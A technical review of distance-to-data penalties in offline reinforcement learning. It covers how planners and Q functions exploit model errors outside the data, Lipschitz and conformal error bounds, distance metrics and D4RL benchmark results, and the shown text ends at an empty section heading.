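# Distance-to-data penalties in offline reinforcement learning: keeping decisions where the training data can support them

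## What goes wrong when decisions are optimised against a model trained on fixed data?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without running trials of its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is often too slow, expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but past patients' treatment histories could serve as training data. The usual approach is to fit a model to the record and then search for the decisions that the model rates highest. This search tends to select decisions whose ratings are wrong. One remedy is a distance-to-data penalty, which lowers a decision's rating more the further the decision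 is from the recorded examples.

### The setting

At each step the controlled system is in a state s (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds). The program takes an action a (such as applying motor torques) and receives a reward r, and the system moves to a next state s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions given states. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, with the discount factor γ a little below 1.

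In the offline setting, the program has only a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The process that chose the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy. It may be a doctor, a hand-written controller, an earlier learning program or a mixture of these, and its exact form is often unknown.

To beat the behaviour policy, the learner has to act differently from it, so it must predict what would happen if it took actions that the data may not contain. Levine and colleagues consider this the root difficulty. Standard machine learning assumes that new inputs will resemble the training inputs, while offline reinforcement learning is intended to change them. A state or action that the data-collecting process would rarely or never produce is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

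A program can answer the "what if" questions with either of two kinds of learned function. A dynamics model, also called a world model, predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the program can use it to simulate a sequence of actions. A Q function, Q(s,a), estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Both are usually neural networks, and both return a precise-looking number for any input, even one unlike anything in the dataset.

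### How a planner exploits a dynamics model

A planner proposes a sequence of actions, runs the dynamics model forward, adds up the predicted rewards, and adjusts the sequence to raise the total. A sequence can score well because it is good or because model error inflates its predicted reward, and the procedure does not distinguish between the two cases. The planner therefore tends to settle on inputs whose predicted reward is high only because of model error, a problem called model exploitation. Good average accuracy on the dataset gives little protection, because the planner can choose inputs unlike those in the dataset.

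*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows this on a cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart has to swing a hinged pole upright. The planner chose actions for 60 steps using a learned dynamics model. Without a penalty for leaving the training data, the planned trajectory left the region the data covered, and with the penalty it stayed inside. States drift here as well as actions, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so one step outside the data can take the rest of the plan outside it too. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this kind of model bias first among the limitations of model-based methods.

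Planning with an unpenalised model can still be useful. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, ran a model-based algorithm designed for online use on two offline tasks, and it substantially outperformed soft actor-critic, a standard method built on a Q function. They suggest this may be because a dynamics model gets a usable training signal from every transition and learns by supervised fitting, which is more stable than Q-function learning.

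### How an overestimate spreads through a Q function

A Q function learns partly from its own output. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the training procedure forms a temporal-difference target,

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ = π(s′),

and moves the estimate a small step η towards it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [y − Q(s,a)].

The state, action, reward and next state come from the dataset, but the policy being learned chooses the next action a′, so the pair (s′, a′) may appear nowhere in the data. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if Q(s′, a′) is too high, the target is too high, which raises the value of the recorded pair (s, a), and the error then passes to the state-action pairs that lead to s. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018)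 call the underlying fault extrapolation error, meaning that state-action pairs missing from the training data are given unrealistic values.

Extrapolation errors need not lean upwards. The upward lean comes from choosing the maximum. Suppose a state offers five actions, of which the dataset contains only A and B:

| Action | In the dataset? | True value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
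| A | yes | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| B | yes | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| C | no | 8 | 2 | −6 |
| D | no | 6 | 13 | +7 |
| E | no | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The five errors average zero, but a policy that takes the highest estimate picks D, the action with the largest overestimate and the lowest true value. D's estimated value is 13 and its true value is 6, while A would have given 10. Searching over more actions tends to increase the overestimate. If all the actions were equally good and their errors were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the highest of 10 estimates would exceed the true value by about 1.5 on average, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5.

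Using the 13 in the temporal-difference target, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, gives the preceding pair a target of 1 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7. The correct target, with A as the next action, is 10. A single error shrinks as it propagates back, because each step multiplies it by 0.9. But if the maximisation at every state adds a new overestimate of 3, the accumulated error is 2.7 after one step back and 5.13 after two, and it approaches 27, while the true value is 10.

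Fujimoto and colleagues looked for this effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an algorithm that trains a Q network and a policy network together. They trained a DDPG learner on three fixed datasets:

- every transition from a million steps of another DDPG agent's training, with heavy random noise on its actions for variety;
- the experience of a second DDPG agent while that agent was itself learning, so that both trained on identical data at the same time;
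- a million transitions from a trained expert.

The offline learner did significantly worse in every case than the agent that had collected the data. The most informative comparison trained both agents with the same algorithm on the same data, so the only difference was which agent had chosen the actions. When trained on the expert's data, the learner soon began choosing non-expert actions that its Q function overrated, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

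More data of the same sort does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which soft actor-critic, trained offline to control a simulated running robot, first improves and then collapses. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, even though it looks like overfitting.

### Why trial and error repairs the damage

An online learner with the same five estimates would also choose D. It would receive about 6, the estimate for D would fall, and A would soon have the highest estimate. The overestimate leads to a few bad trials, but they provide information. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even be useful, because it leads the learner to try actions it has little data on, a strategy called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

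In offline training, the agent never tries the action, and no recorded transition contradicts the estimate of 13, so the error remains and further training spreads it to other estimates. It shows up only when someone runs the policy in the real environment. Likewise, no later observation will correct a dynamics model's mistakes in unvisited regions.

In these regions the learner faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself. If the dataset records an action ten thousand times and it succeeds in half of them, its next outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but its average value is well known, so an optimiser has little error to exploit. An action with no records can be more dangerous, even if its outcome is deterministic, because its estimated value may be far off. A guard against exploitation should therefore respond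 to epistemic uncertainty, and distance from the data is a natural proxy for it.

### Likely, supported, or somewhere in between

"Close to the data" can mean several things, and methods that sound alike often differ in which meaning they use. For example, in a given state, the behaviour policy might steer left 95% of the time, with an action between −1.2 and −0.8, and right the other 5%, with an action between 0.8 and 1.2.

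The action −1 is likely under the data. The action +1 is unlikely but inside the support, the set of state-action pairs to which the data-collecting process gives non-zero probability or density. The action 0 is outside the support because the behaviour policy never goes straight on. But it is inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points, which includes the gaps between them. If the two clusters exist because drivers were going round a tree, 0 is the one action to avoid. The action 2 is outside the hull.

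A rule that keeps a policy close to the data's action probabilities makes it copy the behaviour policy's habits, including the bad ones. Levine and colleagues give the example of a uniformly random behaviour policy. Its data cover every action, so offline learning should do well, but a constraint that matches probabilities would force the learned policy to remain largely random. They also reproduce an example on a line of cells where the behaviour policy strongly prefers stepping left and so seldom reaches the goal. A policy held to those proportions also does poorly, whereas one restricted only to the support, meaning the actions that appear in the data, can take the rarer action every time and finds the best route.

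Support cannot be observed directly. A dataset is a finite sample, so when actions are continuous, it does not determine the support's exact boundary. An action can also be inside the support but far from every recorded example, which leaves a learned model little data on which to base its prediction. The convex hull of a dataset can be determined exactly, but membership is weak evidence that the data cover an action when the hull contains large gaps. Ran and colleagues describe the DOGE method as keeping the policy within this hull. Distance to the nearest recorded example is a fourth notion, and it does not fully agree with any of the other three. In the steering example, it gives 0 a substantial penalty even though 0 is in the hull, and it treats −1 and +1 similarly even though their probabilities differ.

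### The general remedy

Most of the methods in this field can be read as versions of one idea. Instead of maximising predicted reward, maximise

r(s,a) − λ u(s,a),

summed over the steps of a plan or the life of a policy. Here u(s,a) measures uncertainty about the pair (s,a), and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the optimiser must expect in return for a unit of it.

In the five-action example, let u be 1 for A and B, 6 for C and E, and 8 for D, and subtract λu from the estimated values. With λ = 1, the scores become 8.5 for A, 7.5 for B, −4 for C, 5 for D and 0 for E, so the policy now picks A. Each u is at least as large as the error in that action's estimate, so each score is a lower bound on the true value, and A's true value is guaranteed to be at least 8.5. If λ is below 0.5, the penalty is too weak to change the choice, and the policy still picks D.

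Yu and colleagues prove the many-step version for dynamics models. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return only because of steps where the predicted next state is worth more or less than the true one. Suppose u(s,a) is never smaller than the model's error at (s,a), and let c be the most that one unit of error can change the value of what follows. Then each step along the simulated path overstates the return by at most γ c u(s,a), before the usual discounting. Setting λ = γc therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true return, so increasing the penalised return increases the minimum return the policy is guaranteed in reality.

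Such a u is hard to obtain. Yu and colleagues assume one in the proof and use a heuristic estimate in the implementation. The theoretical λ is also very large. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value and γ = 0.99, their general-purpose choice of c is 100 and λ is 99. The proof justifies the form of the objective better than it justifies any particular setting.

The penalty can also reject good decisions, as it would have done if D had really been worth 13. Yu and colleagues argue that a learner sometimes ought to leave the data's support, because the recorded behaviour may be mediocre or the new task may differ from the recorded one. A soft penalty permits this when the predicted gain is large enough. It also lets a policy pass briefly through uncertain regions and come back, which would be impossible under a rule that ends the imagined episode at a fixed uncertainty threshold.

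There are three main candidates for u or its equivalent:

- distance to the data, the subject of this report, which under certain conditions also bounds the model's error;
- ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several separately trained networks;
- lowered values for unseen actions, which conservative value methods build into the training of the Q function, with no separate u.

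*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) also applies the penalised objective to robotics, combining it with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, to discourage the policy from exploiting unreliable predictions.

### The common yardstick

Most comparisons between these methods use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of simulated tasks involving running and hopping robots, mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and road traffic. Each task has a fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator that researchers use to test the finished policy. The data come from sources of very different quality, including random policies, half-trained programs, experts, planners and people. Some of the mazes require stitching, which means joining pieces of separate recorded trajectories into a route that no single one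 contains. The normalised score is 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so a random policy scores 0, an expert scores 100, and other policies can score below 0 or above 100. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still call D4RL the default benchmark for the field, though D4RL's original datasets depend on unmaintained software. They have regenerated its tasks on current software and added a separate set of locomotion datasets with stronger experts, so a score of 100 on those datasets means a higher return than in D4RL.

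## How much does distance from the data reveal about a model's error?

The penalised objective r − λu gives a guarantee only when u is at least as large as the model's error. Distance to the data can serve as such a u if the error cannot change too fast from one input to the next. The maximum rate of change is hard to find, and it cannot be calculated from the distance alone.

### The basic bound

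Write x for a state-action pair, f(x) for the true next state and f̂(x) for the model's prediction, so that the model's error is e(x) = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖. At a recorded pair x_c the dataset contains the true next state, so anyone can compute e(x_c). At a new pair x nobody can. But suppose the error changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, which makes L a Lipschitz constant of the error. Moving from x_c to x then adds at most L times the distance between them:

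e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + L‖x − x_c‖.

If the error at the nearest recorded pair is 0.05, L is 2, and the distance is 0.3, the error at x is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.65.

The inequality holds for every recorded pair, not only the nearest, so Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, take the smallest bound over the whole training set. A near neighbour usually gives the smallest bound, but it may not if its error is large. For example, a pair at distance 0.2 with an error of 0.4 would give a bound of 0.8, which is worse than 0.65.

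L describes the model's error, not the system, so it can be small even when the system changes abruptly, provided the model follows those changes closely. A smooth system can still have a large L if the model fluctuates between data points. To reduce L, Chou and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises steep changes in error between training points.

### The price of smoothing

Exact nearest-point distance is awkward for gradient-based planners, because its gradient changes abruptly wherever the nearest point changes. Suh and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth version, the softmin:

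d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + C.

The sum runs over all N recorded pairs, σ is the noise level, and C is a constant that keeps the result positive. A pair at distance D contributes exp(−D²/2σ²), so the nearest pairs count most. If one pair contributes almost the whole sum, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves D²/2 + C. As σ shrinks to zero, the result approaches this value at every point, with D as the distance to the nearest pair. At larger σ, a point close to many pairs gets a lower value than a point equally close to only one, so smoothed distance also reflects data density.

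Crowding can lower the softmin by at most σ² log N, the amount when all N pairs are equally near. Adding that amount back gives a valid bound again:

e(x) ≤ e(x_c) + √2 · L · √(d_σ(x)² − C + σ² log N).

The √2 cancels the half in the squared distance. Suh and colleagues prove this form in their appendix. Their main text has √(2L) instead, with L also under the root, which looks like a misprint. In the example above, with no smoothing, that version would give a bound of 0.47, although the assumptions allow an error of 0.65.

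The correction grows with σ. Take the same example with a million recorded pairs, and let the nearest one dominate the sum:

| Noise level σ | σ² log N | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact distance) | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 2.24 |

In their D4RL experiments, Suh and colleagues lowered σ from 0.2 to 0.01 in ten steps while optimising each plan, so the bound is very loose at the start and almost exact at the end. The table shows the worst case; if all million pairs were exactly 0.3 away, the bound would instead be 0.65 at every σ. The looseness matters less for choosing a plan than for certifying its error, because σ² log N is the same for every plan of a given length and does not affect which one scores best.

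### Where L comes from

L depends on the error in places without data, so it has to be estimated or assumed. Suh and colleagues suggest using the slopes between pairs of data points,

|e(xᵢ) − e(xⱼ)| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Every such slope is a lower limit on L. If two points 0.1 apart have errors of 0.05 and 0.25, L is at least 2. The steepest slope in a sample therefore tends to underestimate the true L, and a safe estimate has to be larger.

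Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, do this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw many batches of pairs, keep the steepest slope from each batch, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. The distribution's finite upper end is their estimate of L. They then add a margin based on the uncertainty of the fit, so the result exceeds the true L with a probability chosen by the user, 97.5% in their experiments. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the upper end was 0.205 and the margin was 0.011. If a goodness-of-fit test rejects the distribution, the procedure reports failure instead of an estimate.

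The stated probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The method also needs fresh, independent samples of the true dynamics from the region where the planner will use the model, which is a more serious problem for offline learning. An offline learner can hold back part of its dataset for this, but those points come from the same behaviour policy as the rest, so they provide little information about slopes where the policy never went. The dynamics must also be deterministic. With noise, two records can have the same input but different outcomes, which makes the slope between them infinite.

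Jumps cause the same problem even without noise. When a robot finger is a millimetre short of a box, its push does nothing, but a millimetre further on, the box moves. If the model puts this boundary in slightly the wrong place, its error jumps there and no finite L exists. Suppose the error is 0.05 on the near side of the jump and 1.05 on the far side. Between two points on opposite sides, the slope is 2 if they are 0.5 apart and 100 if they are 0.01 apart. If the data contain only the wider pair, the estimate of L may well be close to 2. With L = 2, the bound for a query just across the jump, 0.01 from the last point on the near side, is 0.07, while the true error is 1.05.

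The goodness-of-fit test can detect a jump when many sampled pairs closely straddle it, because the maxima then have no finite upper bound, but not when the sample missed the jump. Contact between objects is often brief, so a dataset can easily have few points near the moment contact begins.

### From one step to a whole plan

Knuth and colleagues built a robot planner on the basic bound. The planner discards training points where the model fits badly, draws a ball of fixed radius around each remaining point, and treats the union of the balls as a trusted domain. The model's error anywhere in the domain is then at most L times the largest distance from a point in the domain to its nearest training point, plus the largest training error. The planner keeps its path at least as far from the domain's edge as this error bound, so a one-step error cannot carry the robot outside the domain.

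To keep errors from adding up over many steps, a feedback controller computes an action at each step that would, according to the learned model, return the robot to the plan. The deviation then never exceeds the error of a single step. The controller requires at least as many controls as state variables, which rules out many robots. It also requires Lipschitz constants for two parts of the model, so the overall guarantee holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93%.

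On a two-dimensional test system, the worst deviation over 70 runs was 0.199, within the bound of 0.215. A planner that ignored the trusted domain had an average maximum deviation of 8.7, even with the same feedback. When Knuth and colleagues switched the feedback off, the average was 12.8 for plans that stayed near the data and 10.4 for the unconstrained planner, so on that system staying near the data did not help without the controller. In simulation, a seven-jointed arm moved around a table in 20 runs without a collision. Its worst deviation was 0.107 against a bound of 0.111, so the bound can be fairly tight.

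Chou and colleagues removed the requirement on the number of controls. Their controller makes the robot converge towards the planned path at an exponential rate, while model error pushes it away. The balance between these effects defines a tube around the plan, and the planner accepts a path only if the tube stays inside the trusted domain and clear of obstacles. A large L weakens the convergence and widens the tube. If the radius of the trusted balls is too small, the domain splits into disconnected regions and no path connects start to goal. A larger radius can prevent this, but if it is too large, the domain includes places where the model is poor, so L rises and the tubes may become too wide to fit. Chou and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car, a quadrotor and a 22-dimensional task of manipulating a deformable object.

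More recent work often replaces L with conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating error bounds. In the basic version, the user sets aside some calibration data, measures the model's errors on them, and takes a high quantile of those errors, such as the 90th percentile with a small correction. If a new case is drawn in the same way as the calibration data, its error will fall below that threshold with at least 90% probability, whatever the model or the distribution. A planner breaks the sampling condition because it chooses its own inputs.

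Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, deal with this by giving calibration points less weight the further they are from the planned state and action. If all the points are far away, the threshold becomes infinite. For a 90% target, the raw weights, each at most 1, must add up to at least 9 for the method to give a finite bound. Even then, the true coverage can fall short of the target. To limit the shortfall, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the probability distribution of the error shifts by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. This is another Lipschitz assumption, about the distribution of the error instead of its size, and its constant is also unknown.

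Their method lets a robot leave the data for a while and keep a wider margin from obstacles when it does. A simulated quadcopter that had to pass near a region with unfamiliar dynamics succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for a planner without error bounds. But when a simulated car started outside its training region, its prediction errors at first fell outside the calibrated bounds, and came back inside only as the car collected new data during the run. A purely offline method collects no new data, so it cannot rely on this correction. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that the planner of Suh and colleagues is faster than its predecessors but lacks formal guarantees. This criticism is fair, and it is partly self-criticism, since Chou is an author of both papers.

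*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines calibration with a rule for staying near the data, in a world model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers. It calibrates a bound on the model's prediction error and uses a second calibration to fit an ellipsoid around most of the compressed data. The planner must keep every state the robot could reach inside this ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is a cruder boundary than a union of balls because it can enclose gaps in the data.

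Conformal guarantees also hold only on average. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) defines its probability over random draws of both the calibration data and a new test case from the same distribution. A planner with a 95% guarantee could be right 99% of the time on most problems but 19% of the time on a type that makes up 5% of them. The basic Lipschitz bound applies to each input separately if L is correct.

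### The same argument for Q functions

Distance can also limit how far a Q function strays from its values on the data. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, the paper that introduced DOGE, prove that for a point x at distance d from its nearest recorded pair x_c,

|Q(x) − Q(x_c)| ≤ C₁ (√m · √d + 2d),

where m is the smaller of the lengths of the vectors x and x_c, and C₁ is a constant that depends on the trained network. The proof applies to two-layer networks of infinite width, trained with infinitely small steps. In that limit a network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of features, which makes its smoothness possible to analyse. Li and colleagues acknowledge the gap between this setting and real networks. One step of the proof also needs a repair: it measures the weight vector by its largest entry where the inequality requires its Euclidean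 length. Defining C₁ by that length fixes the argument.

Near the data, the square root makes this bound weaker than a Lipschitz bound. With C₁ and m both equal to 1, the bound is 1.15 at d = 0.3 and 0.061 at d = 0.003, so reducing the distance 100-fold reduces the bound only about 19-fold.

A larger limitation is that the theorem bounds the change in the learned Q function, not its error. If the true value falls by 10 between x_c and x while the learned value barely moves, the theorem still holds even though the estimate is badly wrong. On three D4RL locomotion datasets, Li and colleagues generated points inside and outside the data's convex hull and found that the largest differences in Q grew with distance from the data. This supports the theorem but does not test accuracy. They did measure accuracy on a small problem, a walk along a line with a reward that rises towards one end, and found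 low errors inside the hull and near its edges.

Li and colleagues conclude that Q functions interpolate well, but their theorem treats points inside the convex hull of the data much like points outside it. The bound has the same form in both cases, and the only extra fact inside the hull is that d cannot exceed the diameter of the dataset. This does little to limit d in a wide gap between two clusters.

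Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, aims for a bound on the error itself. The method, Geometric Pessimism, comes with a theorem about the penalised estimate

Q̃(x) = Q̂(x) − λd,

where Q̂ is the learned Q function and Q* the true optimal one. The theorem has three assumptions: Q̂ changes at a rate of at most L̂, Q* changes at a rate of at most L*, and the two differ by at most ε on the recorded pairs. Going from x to its nearest neighbour and back gives

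|Q̂(x) − Q*(x)| ≤ (L̂ + L*)d + ε.

So Q̃(x) is no higher than the true value if λ ≥ L̂ + L* + ε/d. Wanjari then replaces d with a minimum distance d_min to get one λ that works everywhere, and concludes that Q̃ is a lower bound on the true value for every state and action.

That last step fails in continuous spaces, where unrecorded points can be arbitrarily close to the data, so no finite λ is large enough for all of them. With L̂ + L* = 2 and ε = 0.05, λ has to be at least 2.17 at a distance of 0.3, 7 at a distance of 0.01 and 502 at a distance of 0.0001. With λ = 7, the penalised estimate at a distance of 0.001 can still be 0.045 too high. On the recorded pairs the penalty is zero, so the estimate can still be too high by the full ε.

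The theorem is easy to correct. If λ is at least L̂ + L*, the penalised estimate exceeds the true value by at most ε everywhere. Subtracting ε as well gives a true lower bound and, because ε is constant, doesn't change the ranking of actions.

Whether this is good enough depends on the size of ε. A dynamics model's error on the data can be measured because the dataset contains the right answers. A Q function's error can't be measured this way, since the dataset contains rewards but no true values. In the earlier five-action example, fitting the inflated target of 12.7 instead of 10 would make ε at least 2.7 at distance zero, and no distance penalty applied afterwards could correct that error. A penalty during training might have prevented the overestimate, but the theorem does not cover how training produces ε.

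L* is doubtful too. Wanjari defends both smoothness assumptions by pointing to the structure of neural networks, but Q* is a property of the task, not of a network. In Hopper, as Wanjari notes, the smallest errors can end an episode early, which suggests that the true value can drop very steeply. The theorem also describes a different penalty from the one used in the experiments. Under the theorem's definition, every recorded pair has distance zero, while the experimental penalty depends on the average distance from each recorded pair to its ten nearest neighbours.

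### What remains when L is unknown

A certified penalty for a dynamics model also requires c, the constant in Yu and colleagues' guarantee that converts model error into a change in value. When the error is a distance between states, c is a Lipschitz constant of the value function. The penalty for one step is then γc(e(x_c) + L × distance). With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, the penalty for the step in the first example is 6.4 units of reward, of which 5.9 come from the distance and 0.5 from the neighbour's own error. A plain distance penalty keeps only the distance term, and its weight λ replaces the product γcL.

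In practice, researchers tune that weight. Suh and colleagues chose values between 0.001 and 0.1 for the D4RL tasks, depending on how much each task seemed to benefit from imitating the data. They also penalise the squared distance, which shrinks faster than the Lipschitz bound as a point approaches the data. The penalty is therefore smaller than the error the bound allows at points close enough to the data, whatever the weight.

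Even when L is unknown, distance can rank inputs by how wrong the model could be there, as long as the error changes at a similar rate everywhere and the model fits all the recorded pairs about equally well. Actual errors may not follow this ranking, because it orders inputs by their worst case. For example, a linear model of a linear system can be accurate at any distance from its data, while a model of a robot finger can be wrong a millimetre away. Unless physical knowledge or fresh samples limit L, a distance of 0.3 is compatible with an error of any size.

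## How should distance be measured, and what does it cost to compute?

The Euclidean distance between two state-action pairs depends on the units of each coordinate. Suppose two cart-pole states differ by 0.1 metres in the cart's position and 0.1 radians in the pole's angle. The distance between them is 0.14, but if the angle is measured in degrees it becomes 5.7, almost all of it from the angle. Changing the units can therefore change which recorded example is nearest, and so which plan the penalty favours.

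### Weighing states against actions

A common first step is to divide each state coordinate by its standard deviation in the dataset. This removes the units, but it assumes that a typical variation matters equally in every coordinate. The Lipschitz bound suggests giving more weight to coordinates along which the model's error changes faster. Those rates of change are as hard to find as L, so the standard deviation is a convenient default.

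Actions need a scale too. Wanjari normalises the states but leaves the actions in raw units, arguing that how hard a motor spins has physical meaning. Joint speed, which is part of the state, also has physical meaning, so this argument doesn't settle how much weight actions should get. Wanjari also rescales the distances by their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, because raw distances vary widely between tasks. This makes it easier to reuse one λ across tasks but doesn't change the relative weight of states and actions.

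PRDC, the method of Ran and colleagues, has an explicit setting for this weight. It multiplies states by a factor β before measuring the distance to the nearest record (ŝ, â):

d_β(s,a) = min √(β²‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖²).

Suppose the policy proposes an action in a given state, and the dataset holds three records. Record A has the same state but an action 0.8 away from the proposed one. Record B has a state 0.3 away and an action 0.1 away. Record C has the proposed action but a state 3 away.

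| β | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 | C |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 3.00 | B |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 6.00 | B |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 15.00 | A |

PRDC pulls the policy's action towards the action in the nearest record. It trains on states from the dataset, so with a very large β the nearest record is the one for that same state, and the method reduces to copying the recorded action. With β near zero, the method allows any action recorded in any state, so a hard left turn recorded at a junction would also be allowed on a bridge.

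Ran and colleagues tried β at 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 1000 on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, with five training runs per setting. On the medium-quality Hopper data, PRDC did well at 1, 2 and 5 and poorly at 0.1 and 1000. On data from random policies, 0.1, 1 and 2 beat the three larger values, because a large β makes the method copy random behaviour. The best weighting therefore depends on both the geometry and how good the recorded actions are.

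Ran and colleagues conclude that β needs little tuning, which is fair for locomotion, where they used 2 throughout, but they used 2, 7.5 and 15 for the small, medium and large mazes. This may be because positions vary more in a large maze, so normalising by the standard deviation makes each metre count for less, and a larger β compensates for this.

### Many dimensions, and images

Even with sensible units, Euclidean distance becomes less informative as the number of coordinates grows. Suppose points have M coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The squared difference in one coordinate averages 2, so two points are typically about √(2M) apart. The squared distance has a standard deviation of √(8M). Dividing that by twice the typical distance, 2√(2M), gives the standard deviation of the distance itself, which stays at about 1 even as the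 typical distance grows with M.

For a typical query point and a dataset of a million such points, this works out roughly as follows:

| Coordinates | Nearest point | Farthest point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 7 | 300 |
| 300 | 20 | 29 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 137 | 146 | 1.06 |

*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) derives the same pattern more generally, with the gap between nearest and farthest neighbours tending to a constant while the average distance keeps growing. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that a little noise is then likely to change which point is nearest.

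A ratio near 1 makes the error bound too loose to be useful. With L = 2 and a nearest neighbour 20 away, the bound allows an error of more than 40. The penalty can still work, because adding the same constant to every plan's penalty doesn't change the ranking. However, the small differences that remain may come mostly from coordinates unrelated to the model's accuracy.

Distances are usually more informative in real data than in this example. A robot's joints move together, so its state varies in fewer independent ways than it has coordinates. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) also finds noisy settings in which a point's nearest neighbour is very likely still the correct one, even though the relative difference between near and far distances shrinks to zero.

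A worse problem for images than their number of coordinates is that pixel distance may not reflect how much the state has changed. For example, a robot might appear as a 3 × 3 black square on a white image of 100 × 100 pixels, with white as 1 and black as 0. If it moves three pixels sideways, the old and new squares no longer overlap, so 18 pixels differ by 1 and the distance is √18, or about 4.2. The distance is the same if the robot moves 80 pixels. Darkening the background by 5% gives a distance of about 5, so a small change in lighting affects the distance more than moving the robot across the room. Ran and colleagues add that image states would outweigh the action term in PRDC, which has the same effect as a very large β.

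### Distance by consequences

Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, learn a distance in which two pairs are close if they earn similar rewards and their successors are close. For pairs x₁ and x₂ with rewards r₁ and r₂ and next states s₁′ and s₂′, it satisfies

d(x₁, x₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ E_u[d((s₁′,u), (s₂′,u))],

where E_u is the average over uniformly random actions u, the same action being taken in both next states. If the two rewards differ by 1 now and by 0.5 at every later step, and γ = 0.9, the successors are 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 apart and the original pairs are 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 apart. Mathematicians call such a function a pseudometric because different pairs can have distance zero, here when their consequences match. To find it, start with every distance at zero and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies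 the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the process converges to a unique answer.

If every later action is random, the same recursion bounds the difference between the true values of two pairs by d, so the Lipschitz constant for this distance is known to be 1. This bound does not necessarily hold for the policy of interest, which is not random. Bisimulation metrics, an older family, use the action that makes the successors most different instead of averaging over actions, which extends the argument to the optimal policy. Dadashi and colleagues avoid this maximum because it can be too pessimistic, is hard to estimate for continuous actions and can make network training unstable.

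In practice, a network Φ turns each state-action pair into 32 numbers, and the distance between two pairs is the Euclidean distance between their lists of numbers. A second network, Ψ, does the same for states and learns the average distance over random actions. Many of those actions are OOD, so the training relies partly on Φ's output for pairs unlike any in the data. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles the problem they want to solve, but think divergence is unlikely because the training minimises a positive quantity. Their argument covers only how the metric is learned. When the metric is then used, a policy rewarded for a small learned distance may choose an unfamiliar action that Φ wrongly places near the data. Distance in the original coordinates does not have this weakness.

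The theory also requires deterministic dynamics. If an action's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, two records of that action differ in reward half the time, so its estimated distance from itself is at least 0.5. Sparse rewards cause the opposite error, making distances too small. In a small grid world with one rewarded square, the learned distance accounted for the walls but tended to merge states far from the reward. A penalty based on this distance would be weak in those states even if the data contained few records of them.

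The D4RL results give little reason to prefer the learned distance on low-dimensional tasks. Averaged over twelve locomotion datasets, the normalised score was 48.0 with the learned distance, 47.0 with plain Euclidean distance and 7.3 with neither. On twelve robot-hand datasets, the figures were 45.0, 43.2 and −0.6. Euclidean distance would be slightly ahead on the hand datasets without one task, moving a ball with expert data, where the learned distance scored 107.0 and Euclidean distance 77.3. Dadashi and colleagues expect learned distances to matter more for tasks based on vision, but they did not test any such tasks.

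### Distance in a latent space

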